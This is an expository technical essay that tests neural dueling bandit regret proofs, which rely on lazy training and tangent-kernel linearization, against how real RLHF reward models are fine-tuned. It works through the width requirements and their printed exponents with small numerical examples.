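# Do reward models train in the lazy regime? Neural bandit proofs compared with measured fine-tuning

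## Reward models, preference bandits and lazy training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to make its high-scoring responses more likely. People are much better at saying which of two answers they prefer than at grading a single answer on an absolute scale, so each training example for a reward model contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the annotator chose.

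The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person actually made:

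loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

*OR Else* (2026) points out that this loss equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two scores are equal, and that the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The loss falls to 0.049 when the preferred response scores 3 higher than the other, but it reaches zero only for an infinite lead. Gradient descent therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly, more and more slowly, until something else stops it.

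*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard reward model as a decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind today's chat models, whose output at the last token of the response is the score. Developers start from an existing language model and adjust its weights on the comparisons. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of half a billion weights on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The experiment in *OR Else* used 8,000 pairs and trained only a small added network of about a million weights, with the language model frozen.

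### Choosing which pairs to compare

All of these reward models learn from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the learner in a bandit problem gathers its own data. In each round, it picks one of several options, called arms, and finds out how good only that one was. In a dueling bandit, it picks two arms and finds out only which one a person prefers. Language models fit this setup closely. The prompt is the situation, the candidate responses are the arms, and one prompt with one response makes up a complete episode. For this reason, researchers sometimes call this structure a bandit problem, as the RLHF textbook notes.

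*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to estimate the hidden reward. Each round, the algorithm trains the network on all the comparisons so far, then takes the option with the highest estimated reward as its first choice. For its second choice, it adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimate and takes the highest total. The bonus is large for options that past comparisons leave hard to rank against the first choice. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a ridge penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights θ back towards their initial values θ₀ with strength λ.

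Theorists score such an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it gives up by not always choosing the best option. Suppose the best response to a prompt has reward 0.9 and the learner shows the user two others, worth 0.7 and 0.3. Verma and colleagues' average regret for that round is 0.9 minus the mean of the pair, or 0.4. Their weak regret, which counts only the better of the two, is 0.2. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds, and the number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. Since each round yields one comparison, T is also the size of the data set. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that cumulative regret divided by T tends to zero as T grows. For example, if cumulative regret is proportional to √T, a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times the regret, so the regret per round falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

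### A network with two weights

Proving such a bound for a neural network is hard, because the score depends on the weights in a tangled way. The standard escape is linearization. Near the initial weights θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network's output r(x; θ) by

r_lin(x; θ) = r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇r is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, stress that this is linear in the weights and usually not in the input x. Fitting it amounts to linear regression, with the initial gradient ∇r(x; θ₀) serving as a fixed list of features for each input.

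How good the replacement is depends on how far the weights go, and the smallest possible network is enough to see it. Take one input x, one hidden unit that computes w·x, and an output weight a that multiplies the result. Subtract the initial output, so that all scores start at zero:

r(x) = a·w·x − a₀·w₀·x.

The linearization is r_lin(x) = w₀x(a − a₀) + a₀x(w − w₀), and the reward differs from it by exactly (a − a₀)(w − w₀)x, the product of the two weight changes times x. If the preferred response has x = 1 and the rejected one has x = 0, the rejected response always scores 0, so the preferred response's score is also the reward difference. If both weights start equal, gradient descent on this pair changes them by the same amount.

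| Weights at start → end | Score of the network | Score of the linearization | Error as share of the score | Tangent kernel at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → (1.05, 1.05) | 0.1025 | 0.1000 | 2.4% | 2 → 2.2 |
| (1, 1) → (2, 2) | 3.000 | 2.000 | 33% | 2 → 8 |
| (10, 10) → (10.149, 10.149) | 3.000 | 2.978 | 0.7% | 200 → 206 |

After a short step from (1, 1), the linearization is still nearly exact. After a step long enough to give a score of 3, it is no longer accurate. The network then assigns the observed preference a probability of 0.95, while the linearization at the same weights gives 0.88. A linear model could reach a score of 3 on its own, but with different weights (both at 2.5), and with more than one input it would generally have learned a different function.

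The last column of the table gives the neural tangent kernel, introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of their output gradients, ∇r(x) · ∇r(x′), and it measures how strongly a gradient step on x′ changes the score of x. In the two-weight network it equals (a² + w²)xx′. The general formula for two-layer linear networks in *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result. The linearization describes all of training if the kernel stays at its initial value, but if the kernel quadruples, as in the second row, its initial value is a poor predictor of where training ends.

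### Lazy training and feature learning

The third row shows lazy training. The score rises as much as in the second row, but the weights move by only 1.5% of their initial size and the kernel changes by only 3%. Training is lazy when the linearization error stays negligible and the tangent kernel stays nearly constant throughout training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who named the phenomenon in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), stress that this must hold until training stops. Any smooth model follows its linearization at the beginning of training, but it is surprising for a model to still follow it at the end.

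Their test for lazy training compares the fraction by which the loss falls in one small gradient step with the fraction by which the output gradient changes. Training is lazy when the first fraction is much larger than the second. With the Bradley-Terry loss at equal scores, the ratio of the first to the second for the two-weight network is 1.4 when the weights start at (1, 1) and 144 when they start at (10, 10).

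The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the gradients or the internal representations change enough to alter what the network can fit. Researchers argue about the exact definition, but according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, all agree that the hidden activations for a given input must at least move away from their initial values. The hidden unit's value at x = 1 goes from 1 to 2 in the second row of the table, and from 10 to 10.15 in the third. With a single input, a feature can change in few ways. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves the same one-unit network for inputs with many components, where w is a vector that can turn during training towards the components that predict the answer. A linearization keeps the direction w had at the start.

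Proofs of lazy training usually assume a wide network. Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Lee and colleagues proved that, for a small enough learning rate, a network of large width n stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization. Intuitively, many weights in a wide network can each change slightly and together change the output a lot.

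Scaling a network's output can also make its training lazy. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the three relevant directions. With a multiplier of 30, the same network fits the data while its weights hardly move. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes a continuous scale of richness between these two behaviours, which becomes an abrupt transition only at infinite width. Calling a training run lazy therefore requires specifying which quantity is measured and how much it may change.

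Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, and they concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on hard problems.

### Why regret proofs rely on laziness

Bandit theorists still have a strong reason to want lazy training. If the reward is exactly linear in known features of an option, with unknown weights, then after some number of comparisons standard results give a confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimated weights that contains the true ones with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions that past comparisons have covered and wide in the others, so it gives an error bar for the reward difference between any two options. The algorithm uses this error bar as its uncertainty bonus, and the sum of the error bars over all rounds bounds the regret. This argument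 requires the features to stay fixed. If they changed as the network learned, the coverage gained in round 10 might be of little use in round 10,000.

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, extended the argument to networks by using the gradient of the output as the features. Their algorithm recomputes that gradient as the weights change, so the features move, which makes the analysis harder. The proof uses the gradient at the initial weights, because in a wide enough network the true reward can be written as a linear function of those fixed features. They build the network from two halves that initially cancel, so its output starts at zero for every input. The network has far more weights than there are rounds, so a bound that grew with the number of weights would be useless. Their bound depends instead on an effective dimension, which measures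 how many directions the gradient features of the options spread over.

Verma and colleagues adapt this to comparisons. For a wide enough network, some setting of the weights makes the linearization match the true reward on every option in the problem. The ellipsoid limits how far the linearization at the trained weights can be from that ideal one, and a separate lemma limits how far the trained network can be from its own linearization. Adding the two gives their Theorem 1. With high probability, the network's error on any reward difference is at most

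error bar from the ellipsoid + 2ε,

where ε bounds the linearization error and shrinks as the layers get wider. From there they derive regret that is sublinear as long as the effective dimension grows more slowly than √T. A network close to a linear model thus inherits the linear model's guarantee, at the price of ε.

The guarantee does not depend on feature learning. Zhou and colleagues describe a simpler variant of their algorithm that updates only the linear approximation, never trains the network, and has a comparable regret bound. They still expect the full version to do better in practice, because the tangent kernel does not seem to capture everything a network can represent, but the theorem does not show any such advantage.

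### From bandits to real reward models

Verma and colleagues nevertheless present Theorem 1 as "a theoretical guarantee on the quality of the learned reward model" in RLHF, and suggest that it could be used to evaluate such models. A later paper, *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026), adopts the same tangent-kernel regime and zero initial output as standard assumptions.

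The network in the theorem is not the one most developers train. It is a fully connected network with random initial weights, and in Verma and colleagues' account of RLHF its input is an embedding, a vector that a pretrained language model has already computed from the text. Driss and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned the language model itself, and the loss they write down has no ridge penalty. (Many developers train only low-rank adapters, thin matrices added to frozen weights, which is different again.)

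The theorem requires a width that grows as a power of T and weights that end training close to their initial values. But a pretrained transformer's width is fixed before anyone collects comparisons. The Llama model in *OR Else* represents each token by 2,048 numbers, and would do so whether it was trained on 8,000 comparisons or eight million. Width, depth and the number of comparisons are known for any real reward model and can be put into the theorem. The theorem also contains a constant with no stated value and quantities that depend on the unknown reward function, so these have to be assumed.

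A reward model that fails the theorem's conditions might still train lazily, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The network of 200 units trained lazily even though it was not very wide. Pretraining may also make training lazy, since a pretrained network needs only a small correction, and Simon and colleagues write that, according to recent evidence, the fine-tuning of language models is close to the linear regime. Researchers could test that claim on a reward model by measuring how far the weights move relative to their initial size, how much the tangent kernel changes during training, and what share of the trained score the linearization misses.

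## How far the proofs let the weights move

Verma and colleagues use three steps to derive the linearization error ε in their Theorem 1. They bound how far the weights can move from their initial values during training, then how much the output gradients can change within that distance, and finally how far the network can depart from its linearization. The bound on distance, or weight radius, takes four lines of algebra and holds for almost any model, including a transformer. The other two bounds hold only for a particular kind of random network and are far too large to be useful at practical widths.

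### Four lines of algebra

After t − 1 comparisons, the algorithm trains the network on the loss

L(θ) = (1/m) · (sum of the Bradley-Terry losses on those comparisons) + ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where m is the width. Call the trained weights θ_t. Then:

1. ½λ‖θ_t − θ₀‖² ≤ L(θ_t). The Bradley-Terry loss is never negative, so the penalty alone cannot exceed the total.
2. L(θ_t) ≤ L(θ₀). Training does not raise the loss.
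3. L(θ₀) = (t − 1) · log 2 / m ≤ t/m. The penalty is zero at the initial weights, and because the initial output is zero for every input, each comparison costs log 2.
4. Therefore ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2t/(mλ)) ≤ 2√(t/(mλ)).

Verma and colleagues round log 2 up to 1 and √2 up to 2. Without the rounding, the factor in their distance bound would be 1.18 instead of 2. The weights could reach even this smaller bound only if the data loss fell to zero while the penalty grew to equal the whole initial loss.

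Lines 1 and 3 hold only if the penalty pulls the weights towards θ₀. Ordinary weight decay, with a term ½λ‖θ‖², pulls them towards zero. The same algebra then shows only that the trained weight vector is at most slightly longer than the initial one. Every weight could change sign, a relative change of 200%, without breaking that limit. Verma and colleagues use ordinary weight decay in their own simulations because it is simpler, so the lemma does not cover the networks they trained.

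Without a penalty, line 1 is empty. The Bradley-Terry loss reaches zero only for an infinite lead, so the loss alone doesn't limit how far the weights move. A short run with small steps can limit the distance instead. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, Cao and Gu (2019) train on the cross-entropy loss without a penalty, taking n steps, one per example, with a learning rate proportional to 1/(m√n). The length of their network's output gradient is at most of order √(mL), where L is the depth, so the weights move a distance of at most order √(nL/m) in n steps. This bound depends on the number of examples and the width in the same way as Verma and colleagues' radius. A developer who trains without a penalty could also calculate a radius from the number of steps and the largest possible length of each step.

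The zero initial output matters much less. Only line 3 uses it, and equal starting scores within each pair would be enough there. The lemma doesn't need even that. If the initial network ranks some pairs wrongly, by up to 1.85 points each, then each comparison adds at most 2 to the loss instead of log 2, and the radius of 2√(t/(mλ)) still holds because the proof rounds generously. A developer who adds a new scoring layer to a language model can also set that layer's weights to zero, which makes every initial score zero.

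Zhou and colleagues, who prove the same radius for a squared loss, do not assume line 2. They follow gradient descent for a fixed number of steps and compare its path with the path it would take on the linearized network. The linearized path stays within √(t/(mλ)) of the start. In a wide enough network, the real path stays within the same distance of the linearized one, and the two distances add up to the radius. Verma and colleagues avoid this argument by treating θ_t as the minimizer of the loss, so their radius holds at any width. Line 2 is easy to check for a real training run by comparing the penalized loss before and after.

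The width appears in the radius only because Verma and colleagues divide the data term by m. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, multiply the penalty by m instead, which comes to the same thing. Relative to the average loss per comparison, the penalty has a strength of about mλ/t, and the radius is 2 divided by the square root of that strength. A narrow network with a correspondingly larger λ would have exactly the same radius as a wide one. Theorists can afford such a strong penalty in a wide network because they multiply its output by √m. The gradients then grow like √m too, and a very small change in the weights is enough to change the score. (Verma and colleagues print their network without the factor √m, but the lemmas they borrow are about networks that have it.)

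### From the radius to the linearization error

Let τ stand for the radius 2√(t/(mλ)). For weights within that distance of θ₀, Verma and colleagues' Lemma 4 limits the drift of the gradient to

‖∇r(x; θ_t) − ∇r(x; θ₀)‖ ≤ C₁ · τ^(1/3) · L^(7/2) · √(m log m),

where C₁ is a constant with no stated value. This kind of bound goes back to Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They study networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The gradient of such a network depends on which units are on, so it jumps whenever a unit switches.

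A rough count explains the exponent 1/3. In a layer of m units, each unit's input is typically about 1/√m in size. Changing the layer's weights by τ can shift the vector of these inputs by a length of about τ. A share s of the units start within about s/√m of zero, and all of these might switch. Switching any other unit takes a shift of at least s/√m, which uses s²/m of the total squared length τ², so at most a share τ²/s² of the units can switch this way. The sum s + τ²/s² is smallest when s is about τ^(2/3), so roughly that share of the units can switch. The length of the gradient change scales as the square root of this share, which is τ^(1/3).

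The linearization error follows from the drift. If the gradient had stayed fixed, the network would equal its linearization, so the gap between them is at most the gradient drift times the distance travelled. That turns τ^(1/3) into τ^(4/3), and Lemma 5 reads

|r(x; θ_t) − r_lin(x; θ_t)| ≤ C₂ · τ^(4/3) · L³ · √(m log m).

Cao and Gu proved the underlying result, whose factor L³ comes from summing a factor L² over the L layers. In the two-weight network, which has no ReLU units, the error was the product of the two weight changes, so it shrank with the square of the distance. The exponent 4/3 is worse than 2 when the distance is small. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are large and might not apply directly in practice. They attribute this mostly to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink and expect much better bounds for smooth units.

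Substituting the radius τ shows how the error depends on t, the number of comparisons. The factor τ^(4/3) equals 2^(4/3) · (t/(mλ))^(2/3), and multiplying it by √m gives m^(−1/6) · (t/λ)^(2/3), up to a constant. Verma and colleagues instead print (t/λ)^(4/3) in Lemma 5 and Theorem 1. They also double the exponent for the gradient drift, printing (t/λ)^(1/3) where the radius gives (t/λ)^(1/6). Zhou and colleagues use the same radius and lemmas and have the exponents 2/3 and 1/6.

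Verma and colleagues' version is looser but still a valid upper bound once t is at least λ. It accounts for four of the fourteen powers of T in the width condition, although *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) attributes that condition to the lack of a closed formula for the trained weights.

### What a pretrained reward model lacks

The radius is derived without assumptions about architecture or initialization. A pretrained transformer whose scores start at zero would also stay within it if its developers trained it with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights. Driss and colleagues' loss has no such penalty, so the derivation fails at line 1 for a reward model like theirs.

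The lemmas on gradient drift and linearization error need much stronger assumptions. They hold with high probability when the initial weights are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with variance of order 1/m. The count of switching units relies on this, because it requires the units' inputs to be spread around zero in a known way. A developer instead starts from one set of pretrained weights, which depend on one another and on the training text. The network may still be nearly linear around those weights, but lemmas about random draws give no reason to expect it.

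The lemmas also assume a fully connected ReLU network with input vectors of length 1. Cao and Gu write that their result extends to many smooth activation functions and to layers of somewhat different widths. Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend theirs to convolutional and residual networks, still with Gaussian initial weights. Transformers have residual connections, but neither extension covers their attention layers, which multiply activations by one another.

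Theorem 1 also requires training to reach a stationary point, because the proof of the confidence ellipsoid sets the gradient of the penalized loss to exactly zero at θ_t. A run that stops early does not meet this requirement, and without a penalty there may be no stationary point.

A small new network on top of a frozen language model, like the one in *OR Else*, could come closer to these conditions because its developers can choose the layers, the initial weights and the penalty.

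### A worked example at width 4,096

Suppose that a network meets all of these conditions and has a width of 4,096, which is common among language models with seven or eight billion weights. It has depth 3, takes inputs of 20 numbers, and learns from 10,000 comparisons, with λ set to 1. The figures in the table come from putting these values into the formulas, using natural logarithms and setting every unstated constant, including the powers of 2 from the radius, to 1. They do not appear in any of the papers.

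| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight radius | 2√(T/(mλ)) | 3.1 |
| Norm of the initial weights | √(2m + 2d + 2) | 91 |
| Largest relative weight change | radius / initial norm | 3.4% |
| Length of the output gradient | √(mL) | 111 |
| Bound on gradient drift | m^(1/3) · (T/λ)^(1/6) · L^(7/2) · √(log m) | 10,000 |
| Bound on linearization error | m^(−1/6) · (T/λ)^(2/3) · L³ · √(log m) | 9,000 |

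The initial norm follows from Zhou and colleagues' initialization. The two halves of their network are separate, so half of the entries in the m × m hidden matrix, with m = 4,096, are zero. The other 8.4 million have variance 4/m, so the matrix's expected squared norm is 2m, or 8,192. The input layer adds 2d, or 40, for input dimension d = 20, and the output layer adds 2.

A relative weight change of at most 3.4% does not guarantee lazy training here. The bound on the linearization error is about 9,000, while Verma and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1. Keeping the factor 2^(4/3) from the radius would make the bound 22,800, and using the exponent that Verma and colleagues print would make it 4.2 million. The regret proof works only if the error is tiny, because every round adds a multiple of it to the regret. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* requires 6Tε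 to be at most 1, which here means an error of at most 1/60,000. The bound would meet this requirement only if the unstated constant C₂ were smaller than two billionths.

The bound of 9,000 is looser than one that makes no use of linearity. If the gradient is never longer than 111, moving the weights by 3.1 can change the output of the network, or of its linearization, by at most 346. The two can therefore differ by at most 693, however nonlinear the network is. The gradient drift bound is also uninformative, since it allows the gradient to change by 90 times its own length. Using fewer comparisons would not make the bound useful, because it is already about 19 after one.

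The lemma does not apply to the example, because Zhou and colleagues state it only for a radius of at most a constant times L^(−6) · (log m)^(−3/2). With the constant set to 1, that limit is 0.000057, and the example's radius of 3.1 is about 55,000 times as large. The argument breaks down at this radius because the share of units it allows to switch is roughly τ^(2/3) = 2.1, or more than twice as many units as the network has.

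Zhang and colleagues blame the limits of current tangent-kernel theory for the gap between the widths their theorem requires and the widths that work in experiments. A sharper proof could certainly lower the 9,000, but it could not show that every network inside this radius is close to its linearization, because some are not.

Two small changes to the network in the table give a counterexample. The first changes the hidden matrix by a total of 1, so that for one input x every unit in the second hidden layer receives an extra 1/64. These units' inputs have a standard deviation of 0.022 around zero, so the shift raises the share of units that are on from 50% to 76% and slightly more than doubles their average activation. The second change raises each of the 4,096 output weights by 0.0002. Together, the changes raise the score of x from 0 to 1, but the linearization at the same weights gives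 only 0.47 because it multiplies the new output weights by the old activations. It misses more than half of the score even though the weights have moved by 1.1% of their initial norm and a third of the permitted radius.

The relative weight change is misleading here because most of the initial norm of 91 comes from millions of random entries whose effects on any one input largely cancel. The hidden matrix initially maps a signal of length 1 to one of length about 1.4. A weight change of size 1 concentrated on that signal is therefore large compared with the layer's initial output, even though it is small compared with 91.

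Training would not necessarily end at such a point. Moving the weights by 0.009 along the gradient is enough to raise the score of x by 1, and the ridge penalty favours short moves. A network trained on 10,000 comparisons may well stay much closer to its starting point than 3.1, and it may stay nearly linear, but the radius does not guarantee either.

At this width, a penalty strong enough to keep the network close to linear would also prevent it from learning the reward. Lowering the bound on the linearization error from 9,000 to 1 would require raising λ from 1 to about 860,000. The radius would then shrink to 0.0034, and a gradient of length 111 could move the score by at most 0.37, too little to represent rewards between −1 and 1. Widening the network avoids this conflict because the gradient grows as the radius shrinks, so the reachable scores stay the same, but the error bound falls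 only with the sixth root of the width.

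## How much width the proofs demand

Doubling the width of a network lowers the bound on its linearization error by only 11%, and halving the bound takes 64 times the width. The cause is the factor m^(−1/6) in the bound, and it explains the enormous widths in neural bandit theorems. Suppose a proof needs an error of size m^(−1/6) · T^a to stay below 1. Solving for the width gives

m ≥ T^(6a),

so each power of T in the error becomes six powers of T in the width. Verma and colleagues' T^14 comes from a = 7/3.

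### The four conditions for dueling bandits

Verma and colleagues require the width to satisfy four inequalities. Besides T, these involve the depth L, the ridge penalty λ, the number K of options per round, and two quantities that depend on the problem. One is λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix of all TK options. The other is κ, the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences.

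The mildest condition, T^4, guarantees that some setting of the weights makes the linearization match the true reward on every option. Such a setting exists if the finite network's kernel matrix is invertible. Zhou and colleagues prove the same condition using a bound on each entry of this matrix, which is within e of its infinite-width value once m is of order L^6/e^4. The matrix has (TK)² entries, so its total error is at most TK·e, and this must stay below λ₀/2. Setting e to λ₀/(2TK) gives a width of order T^4 K^4 L^6 / λ₀^4.

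Two more conditions come from the confidence ellipsoid. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss is zero, and that gradient includes a sum over all past comparisons. The sum uses the trained network's scores and gradients, but the ellipsoid requires the linearization's scores and the initial gradients. Replacing the gradients adds an error of one gradient drift per comparison, and replacing the scores adds one linearization error per comparison. Verma and colleagues sum each error over all comparisons, which multiplies it by T. The last condition keeps the linearization error from adding more than 1 to the total regret.

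| What the width has to secure | Error with the printed exponents | Width as printed | Width with corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization can match the reward | T · m^(−1/4) | T^4 | T^4 |
| Gradient drift in the ellipsoid | T · T^(1/3) · m^(−1/6) | T^8 | T^7 |
| Linearization error in the ellipsoid | T · T^(4/3) · m^(−1/6) | T^14 | T^10 |
| Linearization error in the regret | T · T^(4/3) · m^(−1/6) | T^14 | T^10 |

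The last column, which is not in the paper, uses the exponents that follow from the weight radius, 1/6 for the gradient drift and 2/3 for the linearization error. Of the ten powers of T that remain, six come from adding up T errors and four from the growth of the radius with T.

Even a width of T^10 is more than the method requires. The proof measures the errors in the norm that defines the ellipsoid. In that norm, the sum of T score errors of size ε, each multiplied by an initial gradient, is at most a multiple of √T · ε. Using this bound in the third row lowers the requirement to T^7. The fourth row also falls to T^7 if the linearization error is allowed to add √T to the regret, which doesn't change the regret's order because the main term is already that large. A width of T^7 would therefore be enough for regret of order √T for dueling bandits, without a closed formula for the trained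 weights.

The exponent of T also depends on the penalty λ. With the corrected exponents, the third and fourth conditions contain λ^(−7) and λ^(−4), so a larger λ reduces the required width. But Verma and colleagues' regret bound grows with √λ. Setting λ to √T would lower the required width from T^10 to T^8 and raise the regret bound from about √T to about T^(3/4).

The conditions also depend on T through λ₀. Adding options to a kernel matrix can only lower its smallest eigenvalue, and two identical options make it zero. A longer run therefore has a smaller λ₀, and the first condition divides by λ₀⁴.

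### What the T^7 for NeuralUCB leaves out

NeuralUCB is Zhou and colleagues' algorithm for numerical rewards. In their lemmas, they prove that at a width m of order T^7, the weights stay within the radius and the ellipsoid contains the ideal weights. The exponent comes from their comparison between the real training path and the path on the linearized network. The two paths end up a distance of order m^(−2/3) · T^(5/3) apart, and this must be less than half the radius, which is of order √(T/m). The ratio of the distance to the radius is of order m^(−1/6) · T^(7/6), so keeping it below one half requires m to be at least of order T^7.

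The regret theorem requires only that the width m be polynomial in T and the other quantities, and the last line of its proof holds "for sufficiently large m". How large m must be depends on the terms that this line drops. One of them is the linearization error summed over all rounds, which Zhou and colleagues give as m^(−1/6) · T^(8/3). Making it smaller than 1 would take a width of T^16. But this total includes an extra factor of T. The appendix gives a per-round error of order T^(2/3), which the main text multiplies by T in a lemma and again in the final sum. The correct total is m^(−1/6) · T^(5/3), which needs a width of T^10.

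A different term does need a width of T^16. NeuralUCB widens its error bars to allow for the distance between the trained weights and the exact solution of the linearized problem. The proof multiplies this distance by √m and by a factor of order TL, which gives m^(−1/6) · T^(8/3). The appendix counts one factor twice, so the printed version has an extra √T and would require T^19. The factor TL bounds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, but the square root of TL would be enough and would reduce the required width to T^13.

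A width of T^7 is too small for this proof to give a useful bound on regret. The allowance in the error bars would be of order T^(3/2), which would add a term of order T² to the regret bound. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* includes a table that lists the width needed for sublinear regret as T^7 for NeuralUCB and T^14 for the dueling algorithm of Verma and colleagues. The T^7 figure covers only the radius and the ellipsoid, while T^14 covers a whole regret proof. If both figures covered the whole proof and the slips were corrected, NeuralUCB would need T^16 and the dueling algorithm T^10. The dueling proof requires less width because Verma and colleagues treat the trained weights as the exact minimizer of the loss, so they need no allowance for unfinished training.

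### Exploring only in the last layer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, reduce the width to T^3 by computing the uncertainty bonus from the last layer alone. Their network turns each option into d features, where d is the input dimension, and the score is a weighted sum of these features. Gradient descent retrains the hidden layers at fixed intervals. After every round, the algorithm also recomputes the output weights by ridge regression. With numerical rewards this has a closed formula,

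θ_t = A_t^(−1) b_t,

where b_t is the sum of the past features, each multiplied by the reward that followed, and A_t is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of the outer products of the past features. The matrix A_t has only d rows, whereas NeuralUCB's matrix has one row for every weight in the network.

Their regret bound has two parts. One is of order √T, as for a linear bandit. The other is of order T · E / m^(1/6), where m is the network's width and E measures how far its scores are from the true rewards, in a norm that depends on the tangent kernel. If E stays bounded as T grows, a width of order T^3 reduces the second part to order √T. Verma and colleagues require the corresponding part of their bound to be at most 1, which here would take a width of order T^6.

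The error contains only one power of T because the hidden layers hardly train. The theorem limits the learning rate to a constant divided by d² · m · n · T^5.5 · L^6 times a logarithm, where n is the number of gradient steps. The hidden weights then stay within a distance of order 1/(T√m) of their initial values, and this distance shrinks as the data set grows. All the features start at zero, and such small weight changes can only bring them to a size of about 1/T. Xu and colleagues use a learning rate of 10^(−5) in their experiments. With the unstated constant set to 1, the theorem would require a rate below 10^(−33).

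The proof also uses a lemma which implies that the length of the output weight vector never exceeds 2d times the largest reward. This is false for some features. For example, if a single feature always equals 0.01, the reward always equals 1, and λ = 1, then after 10,000 rounds A_t is 2 and b_t is 100. The output weight is therefore 50, but the lemma allows at most 2. The tiny learning rate produces small features like this one.

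Another problem is the assumption by Xu and colleagues that the gradient of the features at the initial weights differs between two inputs by at most a constant ℓ times the distance between them. The second part of the regret bound is proportional to ℓ, and the figure of T^3 requires ℓ not to depend on the width. But they multiply the features by √m, so the gradients and the difference between them at two fixed inputs both grow like √m. If ℓ grows like √m, the second part of the bound is of order T · m^(1/3), so widening the network makes it worse, and T^3 is much weaker evidence than it appears to be in a table of exponents.

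### Carrying the idea over to comparisons

Comparisons rule out the closed formula, because the cross-entropy loss has no explicit minimizer even when the features are fixed. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* replaces it with a bootstrap argument, which proves a rough bound and then uses it to derive a better one. It runs as follows:

1. The penalized loss limits the length of the output weights to order √t, by much the same algebra as for the weight radius.
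2. With output weights of that length, the network's departure from linearity contributes an error of order t/m^(1/6) to the ellipsoid.
3. If the width is at least T^6, this error stays bounded, and the paper can show that the length of the output weights has a limit that does not depend on t.
4. Putting this constant limit back in place of √t lowers the error to order √t/m^(1/6).

The regret bound then contains a leftover term of order T/m^(1/6), just as for numerical rewards. According to the paper, the required width would fall to T^3 if someone could prove the constant limit in step 3 without further assumptions.

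Both last-layer papers change the assumption about the reward. Verma and colleagues assume that it is bounded, whereas the last-layer papers assume that it is a weighted sum of d unknown features of the option. Formally this rules out nothing, since one of the unknown features could be the reward itself. The real restriction is that E must stay bounded. E covers all TK options, so it can grow with T if the network fits the rewards badly or the kernel matrix is close to singular. (Verma and colleagues have a similar quantity in their regret bound, which measures how well the kernel suits the true reward.)

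The dueling version also uses the constant limit on gradient differences, so its T^6 width requirement depends on the same doubtful constant. Its learning rate is even smaller, proportional to T^(−6), so it too describes a network whose hidden layers stay almost exactly at their initial values.

### Delayed labels

*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* returns to training and exploring with the whole network, under the same assumptions as Verma and colleagues. It adds that each label arrives within M rounds with a known probability ρ and is otherwise lost. To compensate for lost labels, the algorithm gives more weight to those that arrive. If Δ is the first option's lead in score, the loss on one comparison is

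log(1 + e^Δ) − yΔ,

where y is 1/ρ if a label in favour of the first option has arrived, and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 1 and no delay, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

As printed, this loss lacks the factor 1/m in front of the sum over comparisons, so it does not support a weight radius like Verma and colleagues'. The radius is instead 2√(T/λ), which is 200 for 10,000 comparisons and λ = 1, whatever the width. The lemma on the linearization error applies only to radii far below 1, so no network would be wide enough for it to apply. The omission may be a misprint, because the paper includes 1/m in the matrix it uses for the error bars.

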